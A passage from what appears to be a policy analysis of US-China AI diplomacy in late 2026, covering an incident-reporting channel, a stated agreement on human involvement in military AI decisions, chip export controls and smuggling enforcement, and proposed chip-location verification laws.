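The United States and China have agreed to far less than this. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

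On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

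Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even if both leaders meant it, "major" is undefined and neither side can check whether the other complies.

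The incident channel is more practical, but it needs domestic rules to work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, so Washington could warn Beijing only about incidents it happened to know of. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

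### Chip export law in December 2026

American export controls use the same bottlenecks as a chip treaty would, but they are meant to keep the best chips from China, whereas a treaty would need China to help count them.

The controls have changed direction several times. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, one of its less advanced AI chips, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. That would be enough to fill about 88 sites of 10,000 chips each. None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

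Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in other countries. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to prevent this. The rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, and China threatened countermeasures. Customers may instead rent chips in countries the rule does not cover.

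Smuggling cases show how slowly enforcement can move. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company suspected of smuggling, before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. It took until 23 November 2026 for the Commerce Department to add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

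Congress may tighten the law through its annual defence bill. As of 1 December, lawmakers were circulating possible additions, according to Lau and colleagues. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. Nvidia has already said it will make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are.

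Location checks would help enforce both export controls and a future treaty, but a permanent sales ban could make a treaty harder to enforce. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to track chips from a second supply chain, which they could do only with Beijing's consent. Barnett recommends controls on chip-making equipment to keep production concentrated. Those controls may delay a Chinese supply chain but also give China another reason to build one.
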